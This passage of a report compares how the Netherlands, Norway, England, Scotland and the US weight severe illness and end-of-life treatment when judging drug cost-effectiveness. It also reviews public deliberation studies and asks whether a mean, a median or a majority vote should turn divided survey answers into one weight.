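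The limits are meant to express what society is willing to pay, and nobody derived them from the health that other patients lose. MAUG's *Naar maatschappelijk aanvaardbare prijzen voor dure medicijnen* (2025), a report on drug prices by the institute and two Dutch regulators, cites two estimates of that loss. Ordinary specialist care produces a QALY for about €73,600, and hospital care for heart disease produces one for about €41,000. Dividing each limit by these figures gives the value weight it implies:

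| Share of future health lost | Limit per QALY | Implied weight at €41,000 | Implied weight at €73,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40% | €20,000 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 41–70% | €50,000 | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| 71–100% | €80,000 | 1.95 | 1.09 |

If the higher estimate is right, the Dutch rule gives the sickest patients hardly any more weight than the patients who lose care to fund their treatment. Most of its effect comes from setting low spending limits for milder illness.

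The limits may soon change. MAUG argues that they are too high to use as prices, because a company that charges the full limit takes everything the extra health is worth to society. It wants the acceptable price to fall when the evidence is weak, when total spending on a drug is high, or when the company has probably recovered its investment. A group of experts has separately advised the government to use a single value for all health policy, provisionally €50,000 per QALY. The institute agrees that the values need revising but is keeping all three for now, and MAUG still wants to pay more for severe illness. In *MAUG-advies*, a briefing for the Dutch parliament, Timmers (2026) expected the new framework to be ready in January 2027.

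### Norway

In 2015 a group appointed by the Norwegian government and led by Jon Magnussen proposed six classes of severity based on absolute shortfall. The proposed cost limit is 275,000 kroner per QALY for patients who lose fewer than four QALYs, and it rises in equal steps to 825,000 for those who lose 20 or more. The lowest limit is also Norway's estimate of what it costs to produce a QALY elsewhere in the health service, so the top class has a weight of 3, compared with a maximum of 1.7 in England.

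Officials treat the scale as a guide. According to *Innst. 416 S* (Stortinget, 2026), a report by the Norwegian parliament's health committee, Norway introduced 26 drugs between 2023 and 2025 after a full cost-per-QALY analysis, at an average cost of about 550,000 kroner per QALY, twice the lowest limit.

The weight a treatment gets also depends on how severity is measured. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Submission guidelines For Single Technology Assessment of Medicinal Products* (2018), updated in July 2026, tell companies to measure the severity of a preventable disease from the age when it would begin, and only for the people who would get it. A vaccine against a rare but deadly disease can therefore score as highly as a treatment for it. For a drug that treats a side effect, companies must measure the severity of the side effect, not the underlying illness. A drug for nausea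 caused by chemotherapy might therefore get little or no extra weight, even if the patient has only months to live.

Norway has not adjusted its limits since 2015, although the cost of running its hospitals rose by about 40 percent between 2016 and 2025. In 2025 parliament asked the government to review the limits quickly. The agencies responsible reported in January 2026 that they could not recommend a change, because nobody knew how much more health the service now produced for its money. Productivity growth of 2 percent a year, for example, would have offset about half of the rise in costs. The agencies also noted that recent English studies suggested the Norwegian estimate was already too high.

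The Norwegian Medical Association replied that leaving the limits alone is itself a decision about priorities, because inflation makes them stricter every year. This is correct, but it does not show that the limits were right in 2015. In May 2026 the committee recommended a new estimate from Norwegian data by autumn 2028. Some members wanted to raise the limits immediately, partly because American pricing policy might lead companies to withhold new drugs. Health minister Jan Christian Vestre answered that parliament had agreed to keep foreign and industrial policy out of health priorities. England's government had raised its threshold a month earlier as part of a trade agreement.

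### Two patients under three rules

Suppose patient A could expect 20 QALYs without a disease and 7 with it, while patient B could expect 6 without it and 0.6 with it. England discounts future health when calculating shortfall and Norway does not, but this example ignores that difference and uses the same figures for every country.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute shortfall | 13 QALYs | 5.4 QALYs |
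| Proportional shortfall | 65% | 90% |
| England: weight | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| England: highest limit per QALY | £42,000 | £42,000 |
| Netherlands: limit per QALY | €50,000 (about £42,000) | €80,000 (about £67,000) |
| Norway: limit per QALY | 605,000 kroner (about £42,500) | 385,000 kroner (about £27,000) |

At the exchange rates that Hayes and colleagues use, the three countries would pay almost the same for a QALY for patient A. For patient B, the Netherlands would pay about two and a half times as much as Norway. A drug that cost the equivalent of £50,000 per QALY would be within the limit only for patient B in the Netherlands.

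England treats the patients equally because patient A qualifies through the amount of health lost and patient B through the share lost. This lets NICE avoid ranking them, but it gives up the distinction that the other countries all treat as important.

### How a measure of severity becomes a policy on age

None of these rules sets a different limit for each age group, but someone who can expect 20 more QALYs is probably in their late fifties, and someone who can expect six is probably around 80. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that 65-year-olds have no more than about 15 QALYs left on average, so even a disease that killed them at once would put them only in the fourth of Norway's six classes. In the Netherlands, the same disease would score 100 percent at any age.

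The difference is just as large for the young. A chronic disease might reduce a teenager's expected QALYs from 60 to 39. That loss of 21 QALYs puts the teenager in Norway's highest class. In the Netherlands, the same loss counts as 35 percent and qualifies only for the €20,000 limit.

Proportional shortfall does not favour old people overall. If two patients have the same amount of health left, the younger one has lost a larger share. Younger patients also tend to gain more QALYs from a cure, before any weight is applied. Curing patient A would add 13 QALYs and curing patient B would add 5.4, so the Dutch would pay up to €650,000 for A's cure and €432,000 for B's. In Norway the figures would be about 7.9 million and 2.1 million kroner. The Dutch rule therefore narrows the gap in QALYs gained, while the Norwegian rule widens it. Hayes and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that the Dutch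 institute sees proportional shortfall partly as a balance to a measure of benefit that already works against older people.

An earlier Norwegian commission proposed comparing a patient's lifetime total of healthy years, past and future, with a norm of 80. That would have given much more priority to people who fall ill young. The proposal met a hostile response, and the Magnussen group chose a measure that ignores past health.

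Survey evidence suggests that the Dutch public gives more weight to age than the Dutch rule does. Reckers-Droog, van Exel and Brouwer (2019), in *Equity Weights for Priority Setting in Healthcare*, asked people in the Netherlands how to weight funding for the treatment of different patient groups. When asked about severity and age separately, respondents favoured the more severely ill and the younger patients, with median ratios between 2.46 and 3.50. When the questions combined the two, respondents favoured the younger patients whatever the severity, with median ratios of 1.98 and 2.42. The ratios were generally larger when the groups differed more.

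Respondents told only that one group is more severely ill may be thinking partly about how young those patients are, or how many years they will lose. Reckers-Droog and colleagues conclude that weights based on severity alone may not match what the public wants, and that agencies should consider adjusting for age. Given these results, many Dutch people would probably put patient A before patient B, though their country's rule does the opposite. *Willingness to Pay for Health-Related Quality of Life Gains*, a 2021 survey by Reckers-Droog, van Exel and Brouwer, again found that people would pay more to improve the lives of severely ill patients and of younger ones. Respondents would pay less if the patients died, which is further evidence against a premium for nearness to death.

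The industry-funded survey by Hayes and colleagues has the same problem. They asked 990 people in England and Wales to make person trade-offs between groups with different shortfalls, and left out the patients' ages because NICE may not discriminate by personal characteristics. Respondents thought an illness became severe at a proportional shortfall of about 50 percent and very severe at about 65 percent, far below NICE's cut-offs and closer to the Dutch ones. The median weight levelled off at about 1.7 from that point, so patients A and B would both have received roughly the highest English weight. But because the survey didn't mention age, it can't show whether respondents would treat A and B alike if they knew one was 58 and the other 80.

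An agency may also have good reasons to ignore a preference for the young. Reckers-Droog describes Dutch resistance to favoring the young in Erasmus Magazine's *In the Netherlands, we have ethical objections against age*. Sweden has put a similar objection into law. *Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion* explains that Swedish legislation of 1997 rests on three principles: human dignity, need and solidarity, and cost-effectiveness. Human dignity overrides the other two and forbids officials to set priorities by chronological age, gender, income, talent or social position. Need and solidarity directs more resources to people with severe disease or poor quality of life, even if their treatment is substantially less cost-effective. The principles don't define how much less cost-effective it may be, so officials have to judge.

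Even Sweden cannot easily keep age out of its priority decisions. The white paper behind the law suggests that need depends on how long a disease lasts as well as how bad it is, and an incurable disease usually lasts longer in a 20-year-old than in an 80-year-old. Swedish officials indirectly give priority to the young if they count those extra decades, but ignoring them would mean treating a lifetime of illness as no worse than a few years of it.

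### Scotland and the United States

Scotland treats medicines used near the end of life differently but does not give them a fixed weight. In 2014 the Scottish Medicines Consortium, which advises the NHS there on new medicines, introduced a separate process for medicines that treat conditions that usually lead to death within three years under current treatment. If the consortium is inclined to reject such a medicine, the company can ask for a meeting at which patient groups and doctors describe its benefits. The consortium considers their account and may accept a higher cost per QALY.

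Scotland's process is broader than England's old premium. A medicine that only improves a dying patient's quality of life can qualify, and patients can describe benefits that the standard questionnaire misses, such as dignity or time with family. But nobody outside the committee can tell how much those benefits counted, or check whether they counted equally for the next group of patients.

In the United States, critics of QALYs have mostly objected that they undervalue the lives of disabled people. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars the research institute it created from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for recommending care, and bars Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, from using such a threshold to decide coverage or payment. Medicare also may not use the institute's research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or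 terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's. These provisions protect people near death from being given a weight below 1, without calling for a weight above 1.

Private organisations can still use QALYs. The best known that does is the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which publishes assessments of what new drugs are worth. It considers severity but, as Hayes and colleagues note, has no explicit severity weight. ICER also reports the equal value life year, which counts each year of added life at about 0.85, regardless of the patient's own health. That figure is roughly the average quality of life in the American population. Improvements in quality of life during the years a patient would have lived anyway count as they do in QALYs.

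ICER's measure gives every added year of life the same value, whatever the patient's age, disability or severity of illness. For Helen, the patient in the earlier example whose quality of life is 0.61, one more year would count as 0.85 instead of 0.61, equivalent to a weight of about 1.4. NICE's old end-of-life rule made a similar adjustment, but only for people expected to die soon. Under both, an added year in pain counts as much as a comfortable one, though ICER also reports the cost per QALY, which reflects the difference.

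## What do people conclude after learning and discussion?

After hours of learning about and discussing health budgets, most members of the public still want to give severe illness some extra weight, but many doubt that a short extension of life near death deserves it. They also become more willing to consider cost. Groups in England and the Netherlands did not agree on how large a weight should be.

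### What a dialogue adds to a survey

In most surveys, people work on their own, reading short descriptions of patients and choosing between them. In a public dialogue, a small and varied group meets several times, learns how the health service works, questions experts who disagree and discusses the choices. The organisers record people's reasons as well as their answers. They can learn, for example, that someone wants to treat a dying patient first because that patient is young, which a survey that leaves out age cannot show.

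A dialogue can also supply facts that few people know. Hardly anyone in NICE's 2025 dialogue had realised that the money for a new treatment comes out of other NHS care. People who don't know this may support paying more for cancer drugs without seeing that other patients would lose care.

The Social Agency, which ran the 2025 dialogue, notes that its method can show broadly whether people think a weight is too high or too low, but can't identify a better one. A few dozen people are also too few to show what share of the public holds a view.

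### How NICE's 2025 dialogue worked

The Social Agency recruited 30 people, and 23 finished. They met for ten hours in four workshops between July and September 2025, two online and two in person. Three of the seven who left had lost interest in the topic, and the other four left for reasons such as illness, work or a death in the family.

In the first workshop, facilitators explained opportunity cost with LEGO. A baseboard represented the NHS budget, and each brick represented a treatment, with bigger bricks for more expensive ones. All the treatments were assumed to produce the same amount of health. Once the board was full, adding a brick meant removing another, and adding a bigger one meant removing more than one. Participants also ranked six conditions by severity and found it hard to agree. Some ranked dementia high because of what it does to families, while others ranked it low because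 they thought people with dementia are often unaware of their decline.

In the second workshop, small groups spent about 25 minutes with each of four experts. Jonathan Ives, a bioethicist, presented the case for giving the most to those in greatest need. Allan Wailoo, a health economist who worked on several of the surveys described earlier, presented the case that QALYs already reflect severity, so adding a severity weight counts severity twice. Adam Brooke of NICE explained that extra spending on severe illness takes care away from other patients, whom nobody can identify. Victoria Jordan of the ABPI argued that without a severity weight, many treatments would never reach NHS patients.

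The third workshop put participants in the position of a NICE committee. Each person read about four hypothetical treatments, gave each one a priority score and wrote down why. The groups then discussed their scores and tried to agree. The Social Agency reports the average scores of the 24 people who took part:

| Condition | NICE's severity weight | Average priority score | Common reasons for the score |
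|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal muscular atrophy | 1.7 | 8.0 | It affects babies and young children |
| Sickle cell disease | 1.2 | 7.6 | The treatment was close to a cure, and there were few others |
| Severe asthma | 1 | 7.0 | It affects a very large number of people |
| Late-stage pancreatic cancer | 1.2 | 4.9 | The drug added two months, mostly for people over 70 |

Participants gave asthma a higher priority than pancreatic cancer, although NICE gives extra weight to pancreatic cancer and none to asthma. Very few people based their score on severity alone, even for spinal muscular atrophy, the most severe of the four conditions.

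The facilitators then revealed the prices. Only the asthma treatment was within NICE's normal range. The other three qualified for a severity weight, but it would have changed the decision for only one, labelled "Treatment C" in the facilitators' script. Judging by the order in which the script lists the conditions, this was probably the pancreatic cancer drug, which participants ranked last.

A low score for the drug does not necessarily mean that a participant opposed an end-of-life premium. Someone could mark the drug down because two extra months is a small gain, which NICE's QALY calculation already reflects, and still think that two months should count for more for a dying patient than for a patient with years left. Some participants also said they gave a low score because the patients were mostly old.

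### What participants concluded

Most participants accepted from the first workshop that treatments for severe illness should get some priority. A minority disagreed throughout because they thought this priority was unfair to people with milder conditions.

Learning about opportunity cost made many of the supporters more cautious. Some concluded that the money should go wherever it does the most good, while others concluded that nobody should lose care because their illness is less severe. By the end, many wanted NICE to use the severity modifier rarely, and only for treatments that work very well. They were surprised that NICE doesn't know which patients lose care, and some thought it could not make an ethical decision without knowing. In its response to the dialogue, NICE recommended research on this, especially on whether vulnerable groups lose the most.

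Many participants also doubted the value of extending life by a few weeks or months when someone is near death, and thought palliative care more important. They believed this in part because they assumed dying people would want the same. That assumption is only partly right. In the Australian survey by Kenny and colleagues, a third of the people whose answers showed a pattern favoured the longest survival.

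Participants thought the severity modifier was better than the end-of-life premium it replaced, and wanted NICE to shift priority further away from late-stage cancer. But nobody in the dialogue defined "end of life" or discussed the old rule's 24-month limit. People used the phrase for old age, terminal illness or both. Some of their doubts may have been about spending money on old people, so it is hard to say what they would have thought of a drug for a 35-year-old with a year to live.

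Participants found NICE's cut-offs and its weights of 1.2 and 1.7 arbitrary, and couldn't see where the numbers had come from. This reaction is reasonable, because NICE had fitted the weights to the cost of an earlier policy. Some suggested a sliding scale, which would remove the sudden jumps in weight. They disagreed about raising the weights or lowering the cut-offs. Supporters wanted more help for the severely ill, while opponents feared that other patients would lose more care and that drug companies would raise their prices to match.

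Several proposals to weigh other factors got more support. Participants strongly supported extra weight for treatments that stop an illness from becoming severe, and most wanted NICE to consider the burden on carers and on the NHS. They were divided on age. Many felt young people deserved a fair chance at a long life, but were uncomfortable when they thought about older people losing care as a result.

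Participants worried about displaced care, yet some suggested that NICE should raise its standard threshold in line with inflation, which would displace more care. Jordan had told them that the threshold had not changed in 25 years, but the facilitators treated the subject as outside the dialogue's scope, so participants never examined the downsides of a change. Their comments are therefore weak evidence of informed support for the increase that the government announced that December.

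### Sickle cell disease and who was in the room

Sickle cell disease mainly affects people with African or Caribbean family backgrounds. Several participants from those backgrounds already knew about the disease and argued strongly in the first workshop that it was severe. Others often assumed it was milder until they learned the pain can keep people in hospital for weeks. The sickle cell treatment later received the second-highest score, and some people gave it extra priority because the disease affects a disadvantaged group.

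Most participants nevertheless opposed a general rule giving extra weight to conditions that are more common in disadvantaged groups. Some thought NICE should treat everyone equally, and several thought other parts of government should deal with inequality. More feared a public backlash, perhaps because of the anti-immigration protests across the UK at the time. A few participants, mostly younger people from ethnic minorities, strongly supported the rule and thought the others opposed it because they didn't understand how badly some groups are disadvantaged.

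Four of the 23 people who finished were Black, because the organisers had deliberately recruited more people from ethnic minorities. About 4 percent of people in England are Black, so a random group of 23 would include about one Black person on average, and more than a third of such groups would include none. A group without anyone who knew the disease might have discussed it differently. But the people who knew it were still a minority when the discussion turned to a general rule, and they didn't persuade the rest.

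All three white participants from non-British backgrounds dropped out. The organisers did not recruit anyone who was dying because they thought it would be wrong to ask them to take part. Instead, they interviewed seven representatives of patient organisations and used what they learned to write descriptions of invented patients. So the group that doubted the value of a few more months of life included nobody who was deciding whether to seek them.

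The materials people are given can also change what they conclude. In 2023 Thinks Insight & Strategy ran a dialogue for NICE with 56 people about which topics its guidance should cover. Health inequalities divided that group as well, and some participants doubted at first that these inequalities existed. Some of them changed their minds after reading case studies that focused more on the effects of inequality than on its causes. The group eventually broadly agreed that NICE should support fairness, although many still doubted that it could do much about problems such as poor housing.

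### How much did the sponsor shape the answers?

NICE paid for the 2025 dialogue, set its objectives, commented on the materials and agreed the four statements that participants discussed in the last workshop. The facilitators first asked participants for their gut reactions to paying more for some treatments, then told them that NICE's evidence, though not conclusive, indicated that society thinks it right to spend more on severe illness. People who have just been told what society thinks may be reluctant to disagree.

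The organisers did take precautions. Outside researchers ran the workshops, the experts disagreed with one another, and groups heard them in different orders. Of the 20 people who completed the final questionnaire, 17 agreed that the workshops were fair and balanced and one disagreed. Sixteen thought they definitely or mostly had enough information. One participant complained that the organisers had simplified so much that every answer had to come with the qualifier "based on what we've been told".

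Only ten of the 20 participants believed their contribution would affect NICE's decisions. NICE says it plans no immediate change to the modifier and is using the findings to help design the large survey due in 2027. *Evaluation of a deliberative approach to citizen involvement in health care priority setting*, which examined an earlier English exercise, reported that some people thought the voting questions were leading, and that the results seemed to have little effect on how the local health authority spent its money.

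### What the Citizens Council advised in 2008

NICE had put similar questions to its Citizens Council 17 years earlier. The NICE Citizens Council's *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (2008) describes a two-and-a-half-day meeting at which 26 members voted several times on whether and how NICE should take severity into account. At the start, 20 were in favour. In an early vote on the method, five members wanted to build severity into the QALY calculation, six wanted committees to consider it separately, and the rest were undecided. By the end, 24 wanted NICE to consider severity, and none of them wanted it to use a formula.

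The Council thought that the QALY already took some account of severity, and that adding a separate weight for severity would make decisions harder to understand. It wanted committees to use their judgement and explain it in words. In 2022 NICE adopted the kind of formula the Council had rejected. The Council's approach has the same weakness as Scotland's process for end-of-life medicines, which is that outsiders can't easily tell how much severity counted.

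The 2025 participants were much more comfortable with QALYs, and many came to use them when judging severity. A likely reason is that the two groups heard different evidence. In 2008 a health economist, an adviser on patient safety and a cancer charity's representative advised against weighting the QALY or warned that it could make matters worse, and a researcher tentatively called it premature. One Council member, who used a wheelchair and plainly enjoyed life, filled in NICE's quality-of-life questionnaire and got a score worse than the score for being dead. In 2025 only one of the four experts presented the case against a weight, and participants were assessing a policy that already existed. Involve's *Changing Hats* (2014), a report on how dialogues affect citizens, warns that those who commission and design dialogues have "enormous influence" on their quality and legitimacy.

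The Council met again in November 2008 to consider when NICE might pay more than its usual threshold. According to the NICE Citizens Council's *Departing from the threshold* (2008), two of the 29 members thought it never should. The other 27 voted on 15 possible reasons, including these:

| Reason to exceed the threshold | Votes in favour, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| The treatment saves lives | 24 |
| It would prevent more harm in future | 23 |
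| The patients are children | 22 |
| The illness is extremely severe | 21 |
| There is no alternative treatment | 19 |
| The patients are socially disadvantaged | 13 |
| The treatment extends life | 10 |

More than twice as many Council members would pay extra to save a life as to extend one. Any treatment that saves a life also extends it, so members were presumably distinguishing treatments that lead to recovery from those that only delay death. The drugs that qualified for NICE's premium a few weeks later mostly delayed death. NICE had planned to use the Council's conclusions in a workshop on the level of its threshold, according to PharmaTimes' *Citizens group meets to consider when NICE should back pricy drugs*.

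We can't derive a weight from these votes, but they resemble the 2025 findings. Both groups supported priority for severe illness and prevention, were much less enthusiastic about extending life, and disagreed about disadvantaged patients. Since different people took part and heard from different experts, the similar results are more convincing together than either is alone.

### A Dutch forum on what insurance should cover

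*Increasing the Legitimacy of Tough Choices in Healthcare Reimbursement* (Bijlmakers, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) describes how 24 Dutch citizens spent three weekends in autumn 2017 discussing which treatments basic health insurance should pay for. The organisers chose three people from each of eight groups with different attitudes to life, to get as wide a range of values as possible, and nobody dropped out. The participants discussed eight cases, from dental braces to hip replacements for elderly people, and questioned an ethicist, a health economist and a specialist in assessing treatments.

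The participants produced 16 criteria. The more serious a condition was, the stronger they thought the case for covering it, and they wanted insurance always to cover treatment that saves lives. Several at first rejected cost as a reason to refuse anyone treatment, some in strong terms, but the group came to see considering cost as unavoidable. Participants generally agreed to cover eculizumab, a very expensive drug for a rare and life-threatening disease, because it offered the chance of a partial recovery.

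The Dutch group almost unanimously rejected age limits on treatment, while many English participants wanted some priority for the young. The two groups may disagree less than this suggests, since refusing treatment above a certain age is much harsher than giving younger patients somewhat more weight. None of the eight Dutch cases involved extending a dying patient's life by a few months, so the forum provides no direct evidence on an end-of-life premium.

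Like the English participants, the Dutch participants could say what mattered but struggled to say how much each thing mattered. This was especially hard when a treatment did well on one criterion and badly on another. For obesity surgery, some could not decide whether its effectiveness should outweigh the view that people are responsible for their own weight.

### Does discussion change people's minds?

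The 2025 dialogue doesn't show precisely what people conclude after learning and discussion. Participants answered open questions after each workshop, but the organisers never asked them the same fixed question at the start and the end. The researchers based their finding that many views changed on their reading of the discussions and written answers, and the report seldom gives numbers.

The Dutch researchers Reckers-Droog, Jansen and colleagues (2020) measured participants' views before and after the forum in *How does participating in a deliberative citizens panel on healthcare priority setting*. They used Q methodology, in which people sort statements by how much they agree with them and researchers look for people who sort them in similar ways. Views before and after were largely similar, and support for equal access and for priority based on need remained stable, but participants became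 more willing to set priorities and to consider costs. A new viewpoint also emerged after the forum, which emphasised cost-effectiveness and accepted that a patient's age could matter. The near-unanimous vote against age limits may therefore have hidden some disagreement about age.

Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether people changed because of the discussion or because they had read the materials. *Does deliberation make a difference?*, a Canadian study of a citizens' panel on health goals, reported that nobody had rigorously tested these methods with both a control group and before-and-after measurements, and aimed to do so. *Effectiveness of Public Deliberation Methods for Gathering Input Healthcare* (2015), a much larger American study, compared 961 people who took part in discussions with 377 who only received the reading materials. Discussion increased people's knowledge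 of medical evidence more than the reading materials alone did. This is good evidence that discussion helps people learn, but people who know more can still disagree about what is fair.

*Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting*, a smaller English study, also found that values changed. Sixty patients from two medical practices met twice in groups of five to seven and completed questionnaires at the start and end. About half initially wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs, but many of them no longer did after discussion. A survey taken before the first meeting would have found considerable support for giving such patients a weight below 1, but much of that support was gone two weeks later. The participants also became more sympathetic to health service managers and less sure that their own views should have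 much influence on who gets treated.

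## How should divided answers be combined into one weight?

Every method of combining divided answers into one weight gives some people more influence than others. The same survey can produce very different weights depending on whether an agency uses the mean, the median or a vote. The choice of method would matter little if people roughly agreed, but they often start from opposing principles about treatment near death.

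### Three views of treatment near death

McHugh and colleagues looked for those principles with Q methodology, the sorting exercise also used at the Dutch forum. They collected more than 200 opinions from newspapers, interviews, focus groups and NICE's 2008 consultation, and cut them down to 49 statements, such as "You can't put a price on life". Each participant placed all 49 on a grid from −5 (most disagree) to +5 (most agree). Only two statements could go at +5, so people had to show what mattered most to them.

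The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds people whose grids resemble one another and merges each cluster into one typical grid. They chose 59 participants for their experience or expertise, including doctors, economists, clergy and people who had had cancer, and found three viewpoints:

- Value for money: the NHS should produce as much health as it can from its budget and make no special cases.
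- Life is precious: patients who want a life-extending treatment should get it, and cost should not decide the matter, whether or not they are dying.
- Quality of life and death: cost matters, but some treatments near death are worth more than their QALYs suggest, for example because they give a family time to say goodbye.

When 250 members of the general public did the same exercise, only the first two viewpoints appeared. The third may be partly professional, since eight academics, six of them health economists, helped to define it.

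None of these viewpoints supports the premium that NICE introduced in 2009. People who want value for money would set the weight at 1. People who think life is precious reject the threshold itself, so no finite weight expresses their view. The third group would want the weight to depend on what the extra time was like. An average of their answers might be 1.7, but it would not describe what any of them believe.

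Some of the people who held the second view argued that the country could afford the treatments if it spent less on defence or made drug companies charge less, so the view doesn't necessarily reflect a failure to understand budgets. People can't make this argument in a survey that offers only choices within a fixed budget.

### How many people hold each view

*Is "end of life" a special case?* (Mason, Collins and colleagues, 2018) measured support for the three viewpoints in an online survey of 4,902 people across the UK. Respondents rated their agreement with 18 of the 49 statements, and the researchers matched each person to the viewpoint on which they scored highest. Forty-nine percent matched "life is precious", 37 percent value for money, and 9 percent quality of life and death. The other 5 percent had tied scores.

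These shares are approximate. Rating statements is easier than ranking them, because a person can agree both that life is precious and that the NHS should get the greatest benefit for the population. Mason and colleagues also asked 134 respondents to rank all 49 statements. The short survey had put 74 percent of them in the group their rankings indicated, but only 44 percent of those who held the third view, so that view is probably more common than 9 percent.

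*Are life-extending treatments for terminal illnesses a special case?* reports what 1,496 people from the same survey chose when they faced specific decisions. Asked about drugs for terminal illness that fail the usual value-for-money test, 36 percent wanted no exceptions, 20 percent wanted exceptions for every treatment for terminal illness, and 45 percent wanted them only for some. An exception specifically for treatments that extend life, which was NICE's policy, had the support of 64 people (about 4 percent), while 485 people wanted one for treatments that improve quality of life. Counting those who wanted exceptions for every treatment, 52 percent supported an exception for better quality of life and 24 percent for longer life.

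Respondents also chose how to spend a fixed sum on one of three groups of 100 patients. Fifty-one percent chose to improve quality of life for people with a non-terminal illness, 43 percent chose to relieve symptoms in the last year of life, and 6 percent chose to give dying patients three more months. Even among those who thought life was precious, only 9 percent chose the three months. The descriptions did not give the size of the gains, and the first treatment would help patients for the rest of their lives, so some people may simply have picked the largest benefit. Still, people with opposing principles mostly agreed that extending life was not the first priority for the money.

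For the other two treatments, relief for non-terminal illness and relief for dying patients, the average answers in a person trade-off implied almost equal worth, with a ratio of 0.93 or 0.98 depending on the method. Yet 47 percent of the 1,411 people who made this comparison thought one treatment was worth more than ten times the other, and they divided almost equally over which one. A weight of 1 would be close to the average but would differ from the answers of nearly half of these people by more than a factor of ten.

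### One survey, two weights

The mean and the median are much further apart in the 2024 severity survey by the Office of Health Economics (OHE). Its 990 respondents compared two groups of 100 patients, all aged 45. One group would lose 20 percent of their future health, and the other between 30 and 95 percent. Treatment gave every patient the same gain, equivalent to 2 QALYs.

In this person trade-off, each respondent chose which of two groups to treat, and the survey then added patients to the other group until the respondent had no preference between the two. The survey capped that group at 1,000 patients, so no respondent could give a weight above 10.

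| Share of future health lost | Median weight | Mean weight | NICE's weight for that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 2.22 | 1 |
| 65% | 1.75 | 2.44 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 2.56 | 1 |
| 85% | 1.75 | 2.53 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 1.61 | 2.55 | 1.7 |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very large answers. For the sickest patients, between 85 and 95 percent, the median falls while the mean rises slightly. OHE suggests that some respondents thought 2 QALYs would do little for people who had lost almost everything.

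Suppose a treatment costs £40,000 per QALY and its patients lose 75 percent of their future health. With the median weight it counts as about £22,900 per QALY, and with the mean as about £15,600. Under NICE's rule for proportional shortfall it still counts as £40,000, which is above the normal range. (Some younger patients with this shortfall would lose at least 12 QALYs and so get a weight of 1.2, which would bring the figure down to about £33,300.)

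These comparisons may understate NICE's generosity, because OHE's weights are relative to patients who lose only 20 percent of their future health. The people who lose care when the NHS buys a new drug may be sicker than that. If they typically lose half of their future health, the weight for a 75 percent shortfall is roughly 1.75 ÷ 1.56 = 1.12 using medians, or 2.56 ÷ 2.22 = 1.15 using means. The treatment would then count as about £35,000 per QALY whichever average NICE used. At a 95 percent shortfall, the same calculation gives 1.03 or 1.15, well below NICE's 1.7. Dividing one average by another is crude, but it suggests that how sick the people who lose care are could matter more than the choice between mean and median.

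There are other reasons to be careful with the numbers. Sixty-one percent of respondents had higher education, compared with 34 percent in the census. The ABPI paid for the survey, and two of its employees co-authored the paper in which Hayes, Radu and colleagues presented the results, *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?* But the researchers based their conclusions on the medians, which are less favourable to the industry than the means.

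The order of the questions probably affected the weights too. Everyone started with the sickest group and worked down, so each answer tended to cap the next. In pilot interviews that worked upwards, many people reached the maximum at fairly moderate levels of illness. OHE therefore calls its weights conservative. That may be right, but reversing the questions could have produced a different table. The survey's more cautious 2026 journal version calls for further research to confirm the findings, especially for older and younger patients.

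### What each rule assumes

Divided answers can be combined by taking their mean or their median, which is the value given by the person in the middle. *What is the Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of 'Average' Preferences* (Devlin, Shah and Buckingham, 2017) argues that choosing between them is an ethical decision which statistics alone can't settle. It cites a 1985 British survey on the value of preventing a death, in which the mean was £1.43 million and the median £500,000. The researchers who ran that survey worried that using the mean would let a minority with very high values impose a higher figure on an unwilling majority.

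The same choice affects the QALY. In an example from Devlin and colleagues, 443 people in the UK scored a health state. The mean score was 0.38, the median was 0.50, and the most common answer was 1, the score for full health. A treatment that restored a patient from this state to full health for a year would add 0.62 QALYs using the mean, 0.50 using the median and none using the most common answer. NICE's scores were based on means when Devlin and colleagues wrote.

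The case for the mean is that it reflects how strongly people feel. Multiplying it by the size of the population also gives the total value that people place on a benefit, which is usually not true of the median. But the mean is only meaningful if different people's numbers are comparable. One person may answer 10 after careful thought, while another gives the same answer to protest against rationing. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* notes that economists regard comparing utility between people as problematic or even forbidden, yet researchers routinely do it when they average health scores. Developers make a similar assumption when they average people's ratings to train an AI system.

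Another problem with OHE's mean is that it averages each person's ratio. *Are life-extending treatments for terminal illnesses a special case?* reports a consensus against this method. Suppose one person thinks patient A should count ten times as much as patient B, and another thinks the reverse. Their ratios for A over B are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05. But their ratios for B over A also average 5.05, so each patient seems to deserve about five times the priority of the other. With only two people, the median is also 5.05, but in a large sample the median usually avoids this problem. The Spanish researchers who studied the end-of-life premium avoided the problem by averaging the scores for each kind of patient before dividing one average by the other.

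The mean is also easy to manipulate. Zwicker points out in *The Role of the Mean and of the Median in Social Choice* that a person who votes last and knows the other votes can move the mean anywhere. If 989 people had given a mean weight of 2.5, one more person could raise it to 3 by answering 498. OHE's maximum of 10 prevents this, since a single answer can then move the mean by less than 0.01. But the maximum also limits people who sincerely favor a higher weight, so the researchers' choice of limit partly determines the mean.

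Discarding extreme answers as irrational may exclude a religious or ethnic minority from a survey, possibly in breach of equality law. Devlin and colleagues note that some people refuse to trade away any length of life because of their religious beliefs. In OHE's survey, dropping the ten people who chose the maximum in every task left the median at 1.75 and would lower the mean only to about 2.5, so those ten people don't explain the high mean.

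A majority vote usually leads to the median when the only question is how large one number should be. Suppose five people want weights of 1, 1, 1.5, 2 and 10, and each votes for the option closer to their own. The median, 1.5, beats 1 by three votes to two, and it beats 2 by the same margin. It also beats the mean, 3.1, by four votes to one. The median would still win if the person who wants 10 wanted 2.5 instead.

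That protects the majority from extreme answers, but it can be hard on a minority with a strong claim. Four people who slightly prefer a lower weight will always outvote one person whose life depends on the outcome. McHugh and colleagues warn that simple majority voting on health policy could infringe people's rights. In Mason's survey, no view had a majority, and the largest group's view would require a bigger budget.

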